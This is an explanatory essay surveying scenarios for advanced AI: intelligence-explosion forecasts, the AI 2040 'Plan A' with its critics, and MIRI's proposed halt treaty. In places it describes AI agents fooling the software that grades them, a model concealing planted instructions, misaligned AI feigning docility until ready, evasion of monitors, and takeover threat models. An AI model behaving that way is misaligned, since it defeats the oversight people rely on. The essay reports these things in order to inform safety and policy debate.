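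A future with a low score need not be miserable either. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be free of all the harm and pain in ours. A narrow target can also be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Since nobody knows what the best future looks like, MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many futures are still possible, and people make major decisions carefully. Preparing for viatopia would mean keeping choices open, which people can do without agreeing on an ideal society.

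### The futures in between

AI might also stop improving before it can do most mental work. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a "Plateau" in which developers run out of good training data and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them. Investors lose interest. Smaller, cheaper models spread to phones and laptops, and people use them as ordinary tools.

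The scenario splits when the leading company makes one last, enormous attempt to train a better agent. In the good ending, the attempt mostly fails. AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt, large companies defend themselves against rising cybercrime, and no AI-designed bioweapon appears, partly because biological models are too weak and partly because suppliers have tightened their controls. In the bad ending, the attempt succeeds. Within months a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a group of researchers soon breaks its safeguards. The company urges everyone to improve their security, but few listen, and automated attacks overwhelm small businesses and local governments. Neither ending is an existential catastrophe. Much of the difference between them is technical luck, but better defences would have made the bad ending much less harmful.

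The scenario's plateau, due by late 2026, has not come on schedule. METR instead found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up, though it could still level off later.

In a second middle future, AI keeps improving but people are slow to use it. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect this. A hospital might have access to an excellent diagnostic system and still spend years adapting it, checking its security and training staff. Forecasts of AI's economic effect depend heavily on such delays. In the low estimates that O'Neill and colleagues review, AI raises GDP by a few per cent over a decade, while in the high ones growth becomes explosive. The low estimates assume slow adoption and limited demand, and cover only models of roughly GPT-4's generation, so they are a poor guide to what much stronger systems would do.

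Slow adoption would give workers and schools more time to adapt, but it might not slow the most dangerous developments. AI companies can use their own systems long before hospitals do, so an intelligence explosion could begin while the rest of the economy had hardly changed.

A third possibility is that people become rich but lose much of their control. In the "Big AI" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI agents plan, write and keep people company, and a few American companies come to dominate the industry. After a series of deepfake crises, the US restricts models that anyone can download, which strengthens those companies. In one ending, digital workers produce growth but leave human workers behind. In the other, the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

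In his hopeful account, Amodei suggests that one way people might live once their labour has no value is in an economy run by AI systems. The systems would give people huge resources based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward, a judgement that he says would ultimately derive from human values. If people could never change the rules, though, this would be permanent disempowerment in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, so whether such a world is a success depends on whether its citizens can still vote for a different one.

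### What separates the good branches from the bad

In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort possible futures by how far AI advances and whether the result is good for people. They assign no probabilities, and they think the real future could be a mixture of these worlds or move from one to another.

| World | What AI becomes | What happens to people | What regulation could do |
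|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | A useful tool, but too costly or unreliable for many jobs | Limited benefit and limited harm | Little, because little is at stake |
| Futurama | A tool as important as those of the industrial revolution | Less poverty, with better health care and education | Widen access, require trials and strengthen defences |
| AI-Dystopia | The same technology as in Futurama | Mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny, rich elite | Prevent it by keeping power out of a few hands |
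| Singularia | An independent civilisation that improves itself | Unlimited abundance, provided by benevolent AIs | Nothing, except perhaps speed up development |
| Paperclipalypse | The same kind of civilisation as in Singularia | Extinction | Very little, short of a worldwide halt enforced by armies |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia differ in who controls AI and what they use it for. Aaronson and Barak would protect Futurama with competition law and open science. They add that people could disagree about which of the two a given future was, as they already do about modern capitalism.

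Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ in whether the AIs care about people. Aaronson and Barak accept that AIs could come to care by design or by luck. They describe the usual picture of the bad case as an AI with one strange, overriding goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for AI development to stop, objected in the comments that the bad case doesn't require a single goal. An AI could have thousands of desires, and people would still die if none of them required living humans and a tenth of them could absorb unlimited resources. Barak replied that an intelligent system has reason to conserve other species, since it cannot predict when they will be useful, and that people have become keener on conservation over time. This is only mildly reassuring, because people wiped out a great many species before they learned to value other species.

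Aaronson and Barak suggest there may be good reason to concentrate on the milder worlds, where ordinary rules can make a difference. That works only if people can tell which world they are in. In Paperclipalypse, the AIs may pretend to be docile tools like those in Futurama until they are ready to act.

The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios around two other variables, the pace of progress and how far a single actor dominates development. The team began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. These questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the others, and gave each final scenario two endings.

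This method suits governments that want to test their plans, but the endings do not show which futures are likely. The team left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think these futures improbable, but it found misuse more relevant to policy decisions and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The bad ending of "Plateau" is therefore useful for testing a country's cyber defences, but it is poor evidence that open models usually lead to disaster.

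RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight scenarios for how AGI could affect the balance of power between states. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them, including "The New '90s", in which centralised development gives the United States a clear lead, and "Cold War 2", in which many actors develop AGI and US rivals gain, especially China. Whether an outcome is good depends partly on who is judging it, since the US government may welcome one that the Chinese government sees as a defeat. "The New '90s" closely resembles the lasting advantage for democracies that Amodei hopes for and calls an "eternal 1991".

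The three sets of scenarios conflict on whether power over AI should be concentrated. Aaronson and Barak want it spread widely, because control of AI by a few companies or governments could turn Futurama into AI-Dystopia. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, both concentration and wide access can do harm, the same trade-off that worries Barak in his later essay. In RAND's pair, centralised development helps the United States and decentralised development helps its rivals. These positions are partly compatible. A democracy could lead the world in AI while its courts, legislature and competing companies prevented any one group from controlling the technology. Other countries would still depend on that democracy's goodwill.

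In RAND's third scenario, "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the countries developing AGI to stop. For this to be a good outcome, the malfunction would have to frighten several governments at once and still leave them able to act.

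## The view that the outcome depends on preparation

In RAND's "Corked Bottle" scenario, governments stop developing AGI only after a large malfunction frightens them. People who think preparation decides the outcome doubt that governments would get such a warning in time or know how to respond to it. They expect advanced AI to force a series of hard-to-reverse decisions faster than legislatures, courts and armies can deliberate. Whatever those institutions had worked out beforehand would then matter a great deal.

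### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that events could move quickly. They think AI systems together will probably do as much research as all human researchers within twenty years, a point they call "parity". They then calculate how quickly research effort would have to grow after parity for the world to make a hundred years of technological progress in ten.

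Ten times the effort would not be enough. The easier discoveries run out, and researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. With both effects in a standard economic model of growth, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. They compare this with a cautious scenario in which training runs stop getting bigger and AI never sets off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement. Algorithms still become 10,000 times more efficient over the ten years, and the computing power for running AI grows 1,000-fold. Research effort therefore grows

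10,000 × 1,000 = 10,000,000-fold

or about fivefold a year. In their model that yields more than three hundred years of progress in the decade.

The model treats research as pure thought, but researchers also need laboratories, materials and time for experiments to finish. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, and growth in their cautious scenario is still a thousand times greater than that. They argue that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation. They also argue that progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine.

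That last argument supports their case less than it seems to, because a century's worth of mathematics would not by itself confront a government with a new plague or an army of drones. The case for urgency needs the physical fields to speed up too. The 10,000-fold figure is a guess at how much experiments would slow progress. The calculation also leaves out the years before parity, when AI helps researchers but does not replace them, as at Anthropic in 2026. The authors claim only that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, and they give a self-sustaining software loop a roughly even chance.

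MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason to expect physical change. Machines have never made the economy grow explosively, because people still had to build and run them. If AI can guide robots that build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, that limit disappears. Industrial output could then double every few years, they think, or even every few months. Countries that reinvest more of what they produce would pull ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that these might be dictatorships.

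### Decisions that people cannot make any faster

Technology would advance faster, while people would still think and make decisions at the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrived on its actual dates, but that everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis and later wrote that the Americans would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

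Ordinary institutions cope with new technology by making mistakes and correcting them, which takes time and works only when the mistakes can be corrected. MacAskill and Moorhouse list decisions that might be irreversible. Two countries might ask an AI system to enforce a treaty permanently, and both might later regret it. A country that reached the resources of the solar system first could turn a short technological lead into permanent dominance without attacking anyone. They cite Russia as a precedent, because it used better weapons to expand its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still holds much of that land.

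Digital minds pose a different kind of problem, because nobody knows whether it would be a mistake to grant them legal rights or to withhold them. If AI systems can suffer and the law treats them as property, their owners could repeat factory farming on a larger scale. If each copy of an AI gets a vote, the system that copies itself fastest would win elections. A legislature could debate these questions for thirty years, but it might have only three on the schedule that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

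MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the common argument that people need to solve only alignment because an aligned superintelligence would solve everything else. They argue that some of the other problems would arise before superintelligence does, and that some solutions would stop being available. For example, an agreement to share power after AGI is far easier to sign while nobody knows who will have the power. They accept that other tasks can wait for better AI. The tasks they want done early include building AI tools for forecasting and negotiation, removing rules that stop governments from using AI, and making sure that the politicians and chief executives in charge are competent and accountable.

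AI would also help people make decisions. An AI negotiator could look at both sides' secrets, propose a deal and then forget what it had seen. The better such tools become without special effort, the weaker the case for preparing now. But leaders would still need time to learn to use the tools and to trust them, however fast AI advances.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

MacAskill and Moorhouse list useful measures. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, has tried to write out a whole course of action, year by year, in *AI 2040* (July 2026). The team recommends this course and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow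 it down until the world is ready. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A and compares it with four other plans. Greenblatt had already used similar letters in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranks plans by how much political will they require and how much time they leave for safety work. The table compares the two schemes. Its descriptions of the *AI 2040* plans follow the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

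| Plan | In *AI 2040* | In Greenblatt's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down together | Strong international cooperation gives ten years for safety work |
| B | The US sabotages rival projects to gain time | The US government secures one to three years |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | The leading company has two to nine months |
| D | Companies race to superintelligence | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power |
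| E | (no such plan) | Almost nobody makes an effort |
| S | Everyone shuts AI development down | (no such plan) |

*AI 2040* takes the full shutdown seriously but raises the concern that it would be hard to agree on and would not last. Mowshowitz thinks the world was on Plan D until recently and mostly still is.

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If his estimates are anywhere near right, political will changes the odds about tenfold, which is as strong a statement of the view in this section as anyone has put into numbers. The total risk is the sum, over all the plans, of the chance that the world follows a plan multiplied by the risk under it:

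total risk = p(A) × r(A) + p(B) × r(B) + … + p(E) × r(E)

An example needs figures for every plan. Suppose the chances of Plans A to E are 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20%. Take Greenblatt's 7% and 75% for the risks at the two ends, and invent risks of 20%, 30% and 50% for Plans B, C and D. The total is then

0.7% + 2% + 6% + 20% + 15% = 43.7%

If campaigning or good luck moved ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan C, the total would fall by 10% × (50% − 30%), or two points, to 41.7%. Moving ten points from Plan E to Plan A would lower it by 10% × (75% − 7%), or 6.8 points. The second result uses only Greenblatt's own numbers, so it doesn't depend on the figures for the middle plans.

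The calculation also shows why someone who thinks Plan A is by far the safest might work on another plan. With the same invented figures, research that cuts the risk under Plan D by five percentage points lowers the total risk by 40% × 5%, or two points. The same improvement to Plan A lowers it by half a point, because the world is much less likely to follow that plan. Greenblatt concluded that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies therefore matter a great deal.

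All of these are personal judgements rather than measurements, since no country or company has yet carried any of the plans through to superintelligence. The arithmetic is also right only if the plan itself causes the difference in risk. Governments may cooperate only after a terrible accident, in which case the worlds that reach Plan A could be ones where AI is unusually dangerous. Or the same competence that produces a treaty might have kept AI safe without one. Moving the world from one plan to another might therefore change the risk by much more or less than calculated.

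### How the agreement would work

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes the proposed deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking for himself and not for the project. The scenario includes one large piece of deliberate wishful thinking, a wise American government. Everyone else, including China, behaves as the scenario's writers would expect in reality.

They think China would plausibly sign because it shares many American worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. It therefore controls the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI, which are the one thing inspectors can count.

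The two governments first take control of new chips. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. The governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and they send auditors to check. Next they look for existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. The authors estimate that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, both countries move their chips into licensed sites, where the other side can install monitoring equipment to see what the computers are doing. According to Alexander, that equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready, so it is an obvious thing to start on now.

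Software is harder to count. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Publication is also meant to slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can read. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member calls this slowdown an advantage, since they would rather see AI improve through more chips than through better methods. Romeo Dean, another author, has since conceded that publication alone would not slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

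That is a lot to ask of regulators. A sceptic in the same discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a smoother chatbot, which academics suspect has also become more capable. The American agency has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. By the time it raises the matter, three other companies have copied the technique. The sceptic doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, but is far more confident that they could control factories. Nothing in the proposal really answers this objection, although those who proposed it hope that AI assistants would make the agencies more competent.

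### The timetable to 2040

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new government adopts Plan A in 2029. After an initial pause, the US and China let AI grow more capable again in the early 2030s. They set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. People in every country can use the resulting systems.

In the mid-2030s they stop advancing AI once it is about as capable as the most brilliant people. Alexander explains that safety at this stage depends mainly on control, which means keeping the AI where it can do no harm even if it is misaligned. The connections out of each data centre are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards search everyone who leaves. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior and report it to people. Developers use only models that reason in readable language, because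 nobody is in enough of a hurry to give that up. The authors do not think any of this would contain a superintelligence, so they would stop before building one.

Millions or billions of these systems then work on alignment and on almost everything else. Diseases disappear and the economy grows at double-digit or even triple-digit rates. Every American receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Such growth could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or more than nine, in ten years. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that both can inspect.

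Around 2040, people hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to the AI systems, once they are confident that the systems are aligned. Presidents and parliaments still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Superintelligence soon follows. Alexander says this last step comes quickly only to keep the story moving, and that if the AI systems asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

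The authors think that waiting longer before the handover would be more dangerous. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The START treaties limited nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Each country might also have hidden some of the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found. The authors calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. As chips and algorithms improve, more people could also train a dangerous system on unmonitored equipment.

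These are reasons to finish within a few decades, but not specifically by 2040. Alexander describes about ten years of work by genius-level AI, and a pause that begins in the mid-2030s leaves only about five years before the handover.

### Ngo's objection to the optimism

Richard Ngo, whom the project paid to criticise drafts, published his remaining objections as "Selective Optimism". He calls the scenario an optimistic forecast. It leaves out both what its authors think unlikely and what they think undesirable, so a reader cannot tell why any particular event is included. The handover in 2040 might be the best future they can imagine, or only the best one they think politicians would accept.

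Ngo wants a far slower handover. In the scenario, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and pass control to it the next year, which gives most citizens no chance to understand the change, let alone consent to it. He had advised removing every date after the deal is signed, because the pace from then on should depend on how the research goes and how people vote. He fears that a plan with "2040" in its title will make even the cautious side of the debate seem to want rapid progress.

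Mowshowitz reports that the authors would prefer a slower handover too. Thomas Larsen, one of them, pointed to a supplement that separates the parts they want from the parts they included for realism. Mowshowitz also thinks critics would have dismissed a scenario without dates as too vague to discuss. That is probably true, but the supplement will not reach the many people who hear only that experts want to hand power to AI in 2040.

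A second objection concerns China. Ngo expects AI to cause enough domestic political trouble in China and the United States to make their leaders cautious. American Republicans already fear censorship by AI companies, Democrats fear the companies' owners, and the Chinese Communist Party fears disorder. In his view, a treaty that grew out of national laws would be sturdier than one imposed by two leaders, and writing as if a race were inevitable could help bring one about. Mowshowitz replies that he also dislikes the talk of a race, but that people in Washington think in those terms and would ignore a plan that did not.

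Both could be right, since a plan can prepare for a race without assuming that one must happen. But Ngo's point affects where to start. If domestic rules come first, people who want Plan A can do useful work in their own legislatures long before any agreement with China.

His third objection is that the authors expect AI to become powerful too suddenly. AI's test scores have risen very fast over ten years, but its effects on the world have been modest, and he sees no reason for that gap to close soon. He expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, so that in ten or twenty years control over AI will matter about as much as control of the American or Chinese armed forces does today. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that speeding up AI research is itself an effect on the world, perhaps the most important one. Mowshowitz thinks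 that slower economic growth would make some of the scenario's happier parts less realistic but leave its advice much the same. A slower rise in AI's capabilities would matter more, because the deal can last only a limited time and would spend years of it restraining systems that were not yet dangerous.

### Davidson's objection about dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, thinks the plan could make a failure worse. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which Forethought published, he compares it to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills the streets with wooden scaffolding to study the fire. The deal holds software back from about 2030, but the world keeps building chips, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

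The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases in computing power, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than it would have been without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, after four tenfold increases, the explosion would be roughly 600 times faster. Something that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second. Anyone who broke the agreement could also use all the published algorithms that the consortium had banned.

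How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a plan. Someone who is already 99% confident of extinction has almost nothing to lose from a faster explosion. But for someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the plan could create the danger it was meant to remove.

Davidson had raised this problem with the authors, and their answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The US puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips also stop working unless the other side keeps sending encrypted permission. A country that cheats therefore loses its computers before it can gain much from them.

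Davidson doubts that this would work. The other side would have to detect cheating and respond within days, even though the cheating side might be using millions of expert AI systems to fool the monitors and have soldiers ready to defend its data centres. He worries most that the other side might not respond at all. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of the other, but here each side has to be willing to strike, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. Each side would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then make up most of the physical economy. American chip makers have already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost far less than this destruction would.

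He suggests that a highly reliable AI system could carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could then wreck most of the world's industry.

Davidson would prefer to stop making chips and let software improve slowly. If the deal then collapsed, there would be far fewer chips to fuel rapid progress. This approach has serious drawbacks, because stolen software is easier to hide than a data centre and smaller models might have to reason in forms that people can't read. Davidson is unsure which method is safer, but he would start with this approach because it is easier to undo. If it went badly, governments could permit more chips later, whereas few would agree to demolish factories they had already built. Some of the plan's sympathisers favour a similar version, and one commenter under the announcement guesses that it could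 gain 15 to 30 years.

The team's main reply is that progress through chips suits a deal that both sides can reverse by destroying the chips. This defence depends on the threat to destroy them, which Davidson disputes. A LessWrong reader's comment on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* offers a better one. He sees no fire approaching yet, but thinks that today's AI products are already paying for an enormous stock of tinder, meaning chips. If so, chips will pile up with or without an agreement, and the fair comparison is between a monitored pile and an unmonitored one.

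Davidson also worries that Plan A would improve China's chances of winning a race if the deal failed, because it brings China nearly level with the US in chips and fully level in algorithms. He thinks a Chinese win could end in a single global dictator. Even so, he supports the plan's basic logic and judges that it would lower the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes Davidson's and Ngo's criticisms as constructive.

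### Preparing for a plan that may never happen

Greenblatt says that governments are unlikely to adopt Plan A but that it is worth pushing for, partly because a half-finished version would still help. Strong transparency and some way to verify what others are doing would achieve a good deal without the rest. Kokotajlo thinks people should recommend what would be good even if their audience will probably not listen. He had already revised his estimate of the plan's chances by the time he discussed it with Lawfare, which suggests that no one should rely much on such estimates.

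Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Mowshowitz uses the pandemic as an example. In January 2020 hardly anyone would have believed that governments would soon close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars, and planning that looked eccentric then would have been extremely valuable by March. The example supports having a plan, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would follow it, since many countries had pandemic plans and improvised anyway.

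Mowshowitz, who takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, also says it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has no idea whether it will arrive by then. He proposes that supporters and opponents agree now on a set of alarms, such as unemployment above 25% or a pandemic far worse than the last one, and commit to considering a slowdown if enough of them go off within a certain time. People who expect no crisis could sign because they don't expect the alarms to go off. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because the AI industry has already crossed several of what people once called obvious red lines, with hardly any discussion.

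## The view that superintelligence should not be built yet

Plan A is a timetable for reaching superintelligence, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody should build it on any timetable with methods like today's. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. They make their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary* of the book (2025), they believe that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

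They argue that developers cannot choose what their systems will aim at, that a far more capable system with other aims would displace people, and that people would get no second try. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions, which roughly match these three premises: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

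### Whether developers can choose a system's aims

MIRI's *The Problem* explains that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. They write a learning procedure and run it on huge amounts of data, which produces a network of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Developers can reward what the system does, but they have no method for giving it a particular aim or checking that it has that aim.

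MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was once a good guide to nutrition. When people learned to make junk food, that taste led them to eat unhealthily. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for the goals developers wanted. These would match the intended goals during training but diverge from them once the system was capable enough to satisfy the stand-ins in new ways.

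The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Natural selection has no purpose, but a breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch each generation, pick the gentlest and try again, and developers can do much the same. Barak observes that today's models mostly fail in ways related to their task, without pursuing some hidden aim, which gives this view some support.

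MIRI answers that a system can behave well when convenient without having good aims. It cites a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, and the model kept them secret when tested. MIRI adds that penalising dangerous thoughts may only teach a system to hide them. The experiment shows that a model can conceal an aim, but the researchers had planted that aim, so the result is little evidence of how often such aims arise by themselves. Still, a superintelligence would be cleverer than the people testing it and might know what the test was for, a problem that animal breeders have never faced.

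### Whether such a system would displace people

MIRI thinks an AI could come into conflict with people without hating them, and uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate this. Stockfish keeps playing to win, and if an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. An AI would need the same persistence to finish a year-long project, because long projects keep running into obstacles. As Bostrom argued, people can be obstacles too, because they might switch the system off or hold resources it could use. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the conflict to be as one-sided as a game between a human and a modern chess program.

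Chess may be a poor guide because both players start with the same pieces, while a new superintelligence might start with no factories or soldiers. A commenter who favours a long halt similarly argues, under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, that unless a superintelligence could build an invincible army in a basement, it would need robots and chip factories, which other countries could see and bomb.

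MIRI's Technical Governance Team answers a similar argument in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team expects a superintelligence to invent new technologies, perhaps nanotechnology or methods of psychological manipulation, and thinks people would have no defense against at least one of them. This is hard to assess because nobody has invented these things. But a superintelligence wouldn't need to build an army in secret if people had already given it factories and weapons, as they do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The objection is therefore strongest if countries keep AI out of their industry and armed forces, which most are not doing.

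### Whether there would be a second try

Bostrom had already warned that people might get no second attempt. MIRI argues that many alignment problems appear only in systems capable of serious harm, so the first system able to take over would also be the first real test.

Critics reply that AI will probably improve in steps, so developers can practice on each generation before building a slightly stronger one. MIRI answers that the first systems to attempt something dangerous, such as deceiving their evaluators, do it badly, and observers wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fear. Small steps would help if a system just short of being able to take over resembled one that had just become able to. But a misaligned system that behaves because it expects to be caught loses that reason once it expects to win.

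The critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* include *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The title points to a real difficulty, because if good behavior in weaker systems is almost no evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, very little could change a believer's mind before one exists. That is a reason to be less confident than MIRI's research leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon respond aggressively.

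The case for a halt can survive much less confidence than that. Someone who gave each premise an even chance, and treated the three as independent, would put the risk at

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. But a halt has its own risks, so a high risk from building superintelligence does not by itself show that a halt would be safer.

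### Why more safety research would change little

If the premises are right, extra safety researchers at today's AI companies would mostly improve the behavior of systems that are too weak to take over. Better tools for looking inside a network would help less than people hope. MIRI expects no separate "badness" part for them to find, because the persistence that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous.

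A company that found a warning sign would still have to stop, and so would its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They want alignment research to continue during a halt that lasts as long as the research takes.

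### The agreement that MIRI proposes

The draft treaty, published in November 2025, would start with the United States and China, each with a veto on its Executive Council. Other countries would join later, and those that stayed out would get no AI chips and could face sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A technical body would carry out inspections and update the limits.

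The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions for uses such as medicine |
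| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling, and about thirty models had passed that level by 2025. People could keep using existing models. The team, which calls its limits best guesses, set them low because nobody can tell before training how dangerous a model will be.

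To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed, perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would therefore reach the monitoring threshold in

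10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds

or 7.3 days, and the ban at 10²⁴ in about two years. A university laboratory could still train small models, but it could not easily train a prohibited one in secret.

Inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips. The team thinks they could probably find one with 10,000, is unsure about 1,000, and expects that finding one with fewer than 100 would be difficult. So the legal limit is well below the size that inspectors could be confident of finding. To help find the smaller data centres, governments would use sales records, whistleblowers, spies and short-notice inspections.

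The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, and the 16 chips that once needed two years to reach the ceiling could train an equally capable model in nine days. Countries would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Research on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

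Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, since a researcher can have an important idea without using a data centre. The team says that restricting research is normally a bad idea and accepts that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but it argues that the present course is worse for freedom because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

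If sanctions and other pressure failed to stop someone from building superintelligence, members could launch targeted cyber or military attacks on the project. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it could not build superintelligence after it left.

The halt has no end date. Countries might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. World leaders could also insist on solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, says the necessary research could take decades.

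The team wrote the treaty for the AI of 2025 and warned that the treaty had to take effect before AI could do a substantial share of AI research. Past that point, inspectors would need to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the world may already be close to that point.

### How long a halt could last

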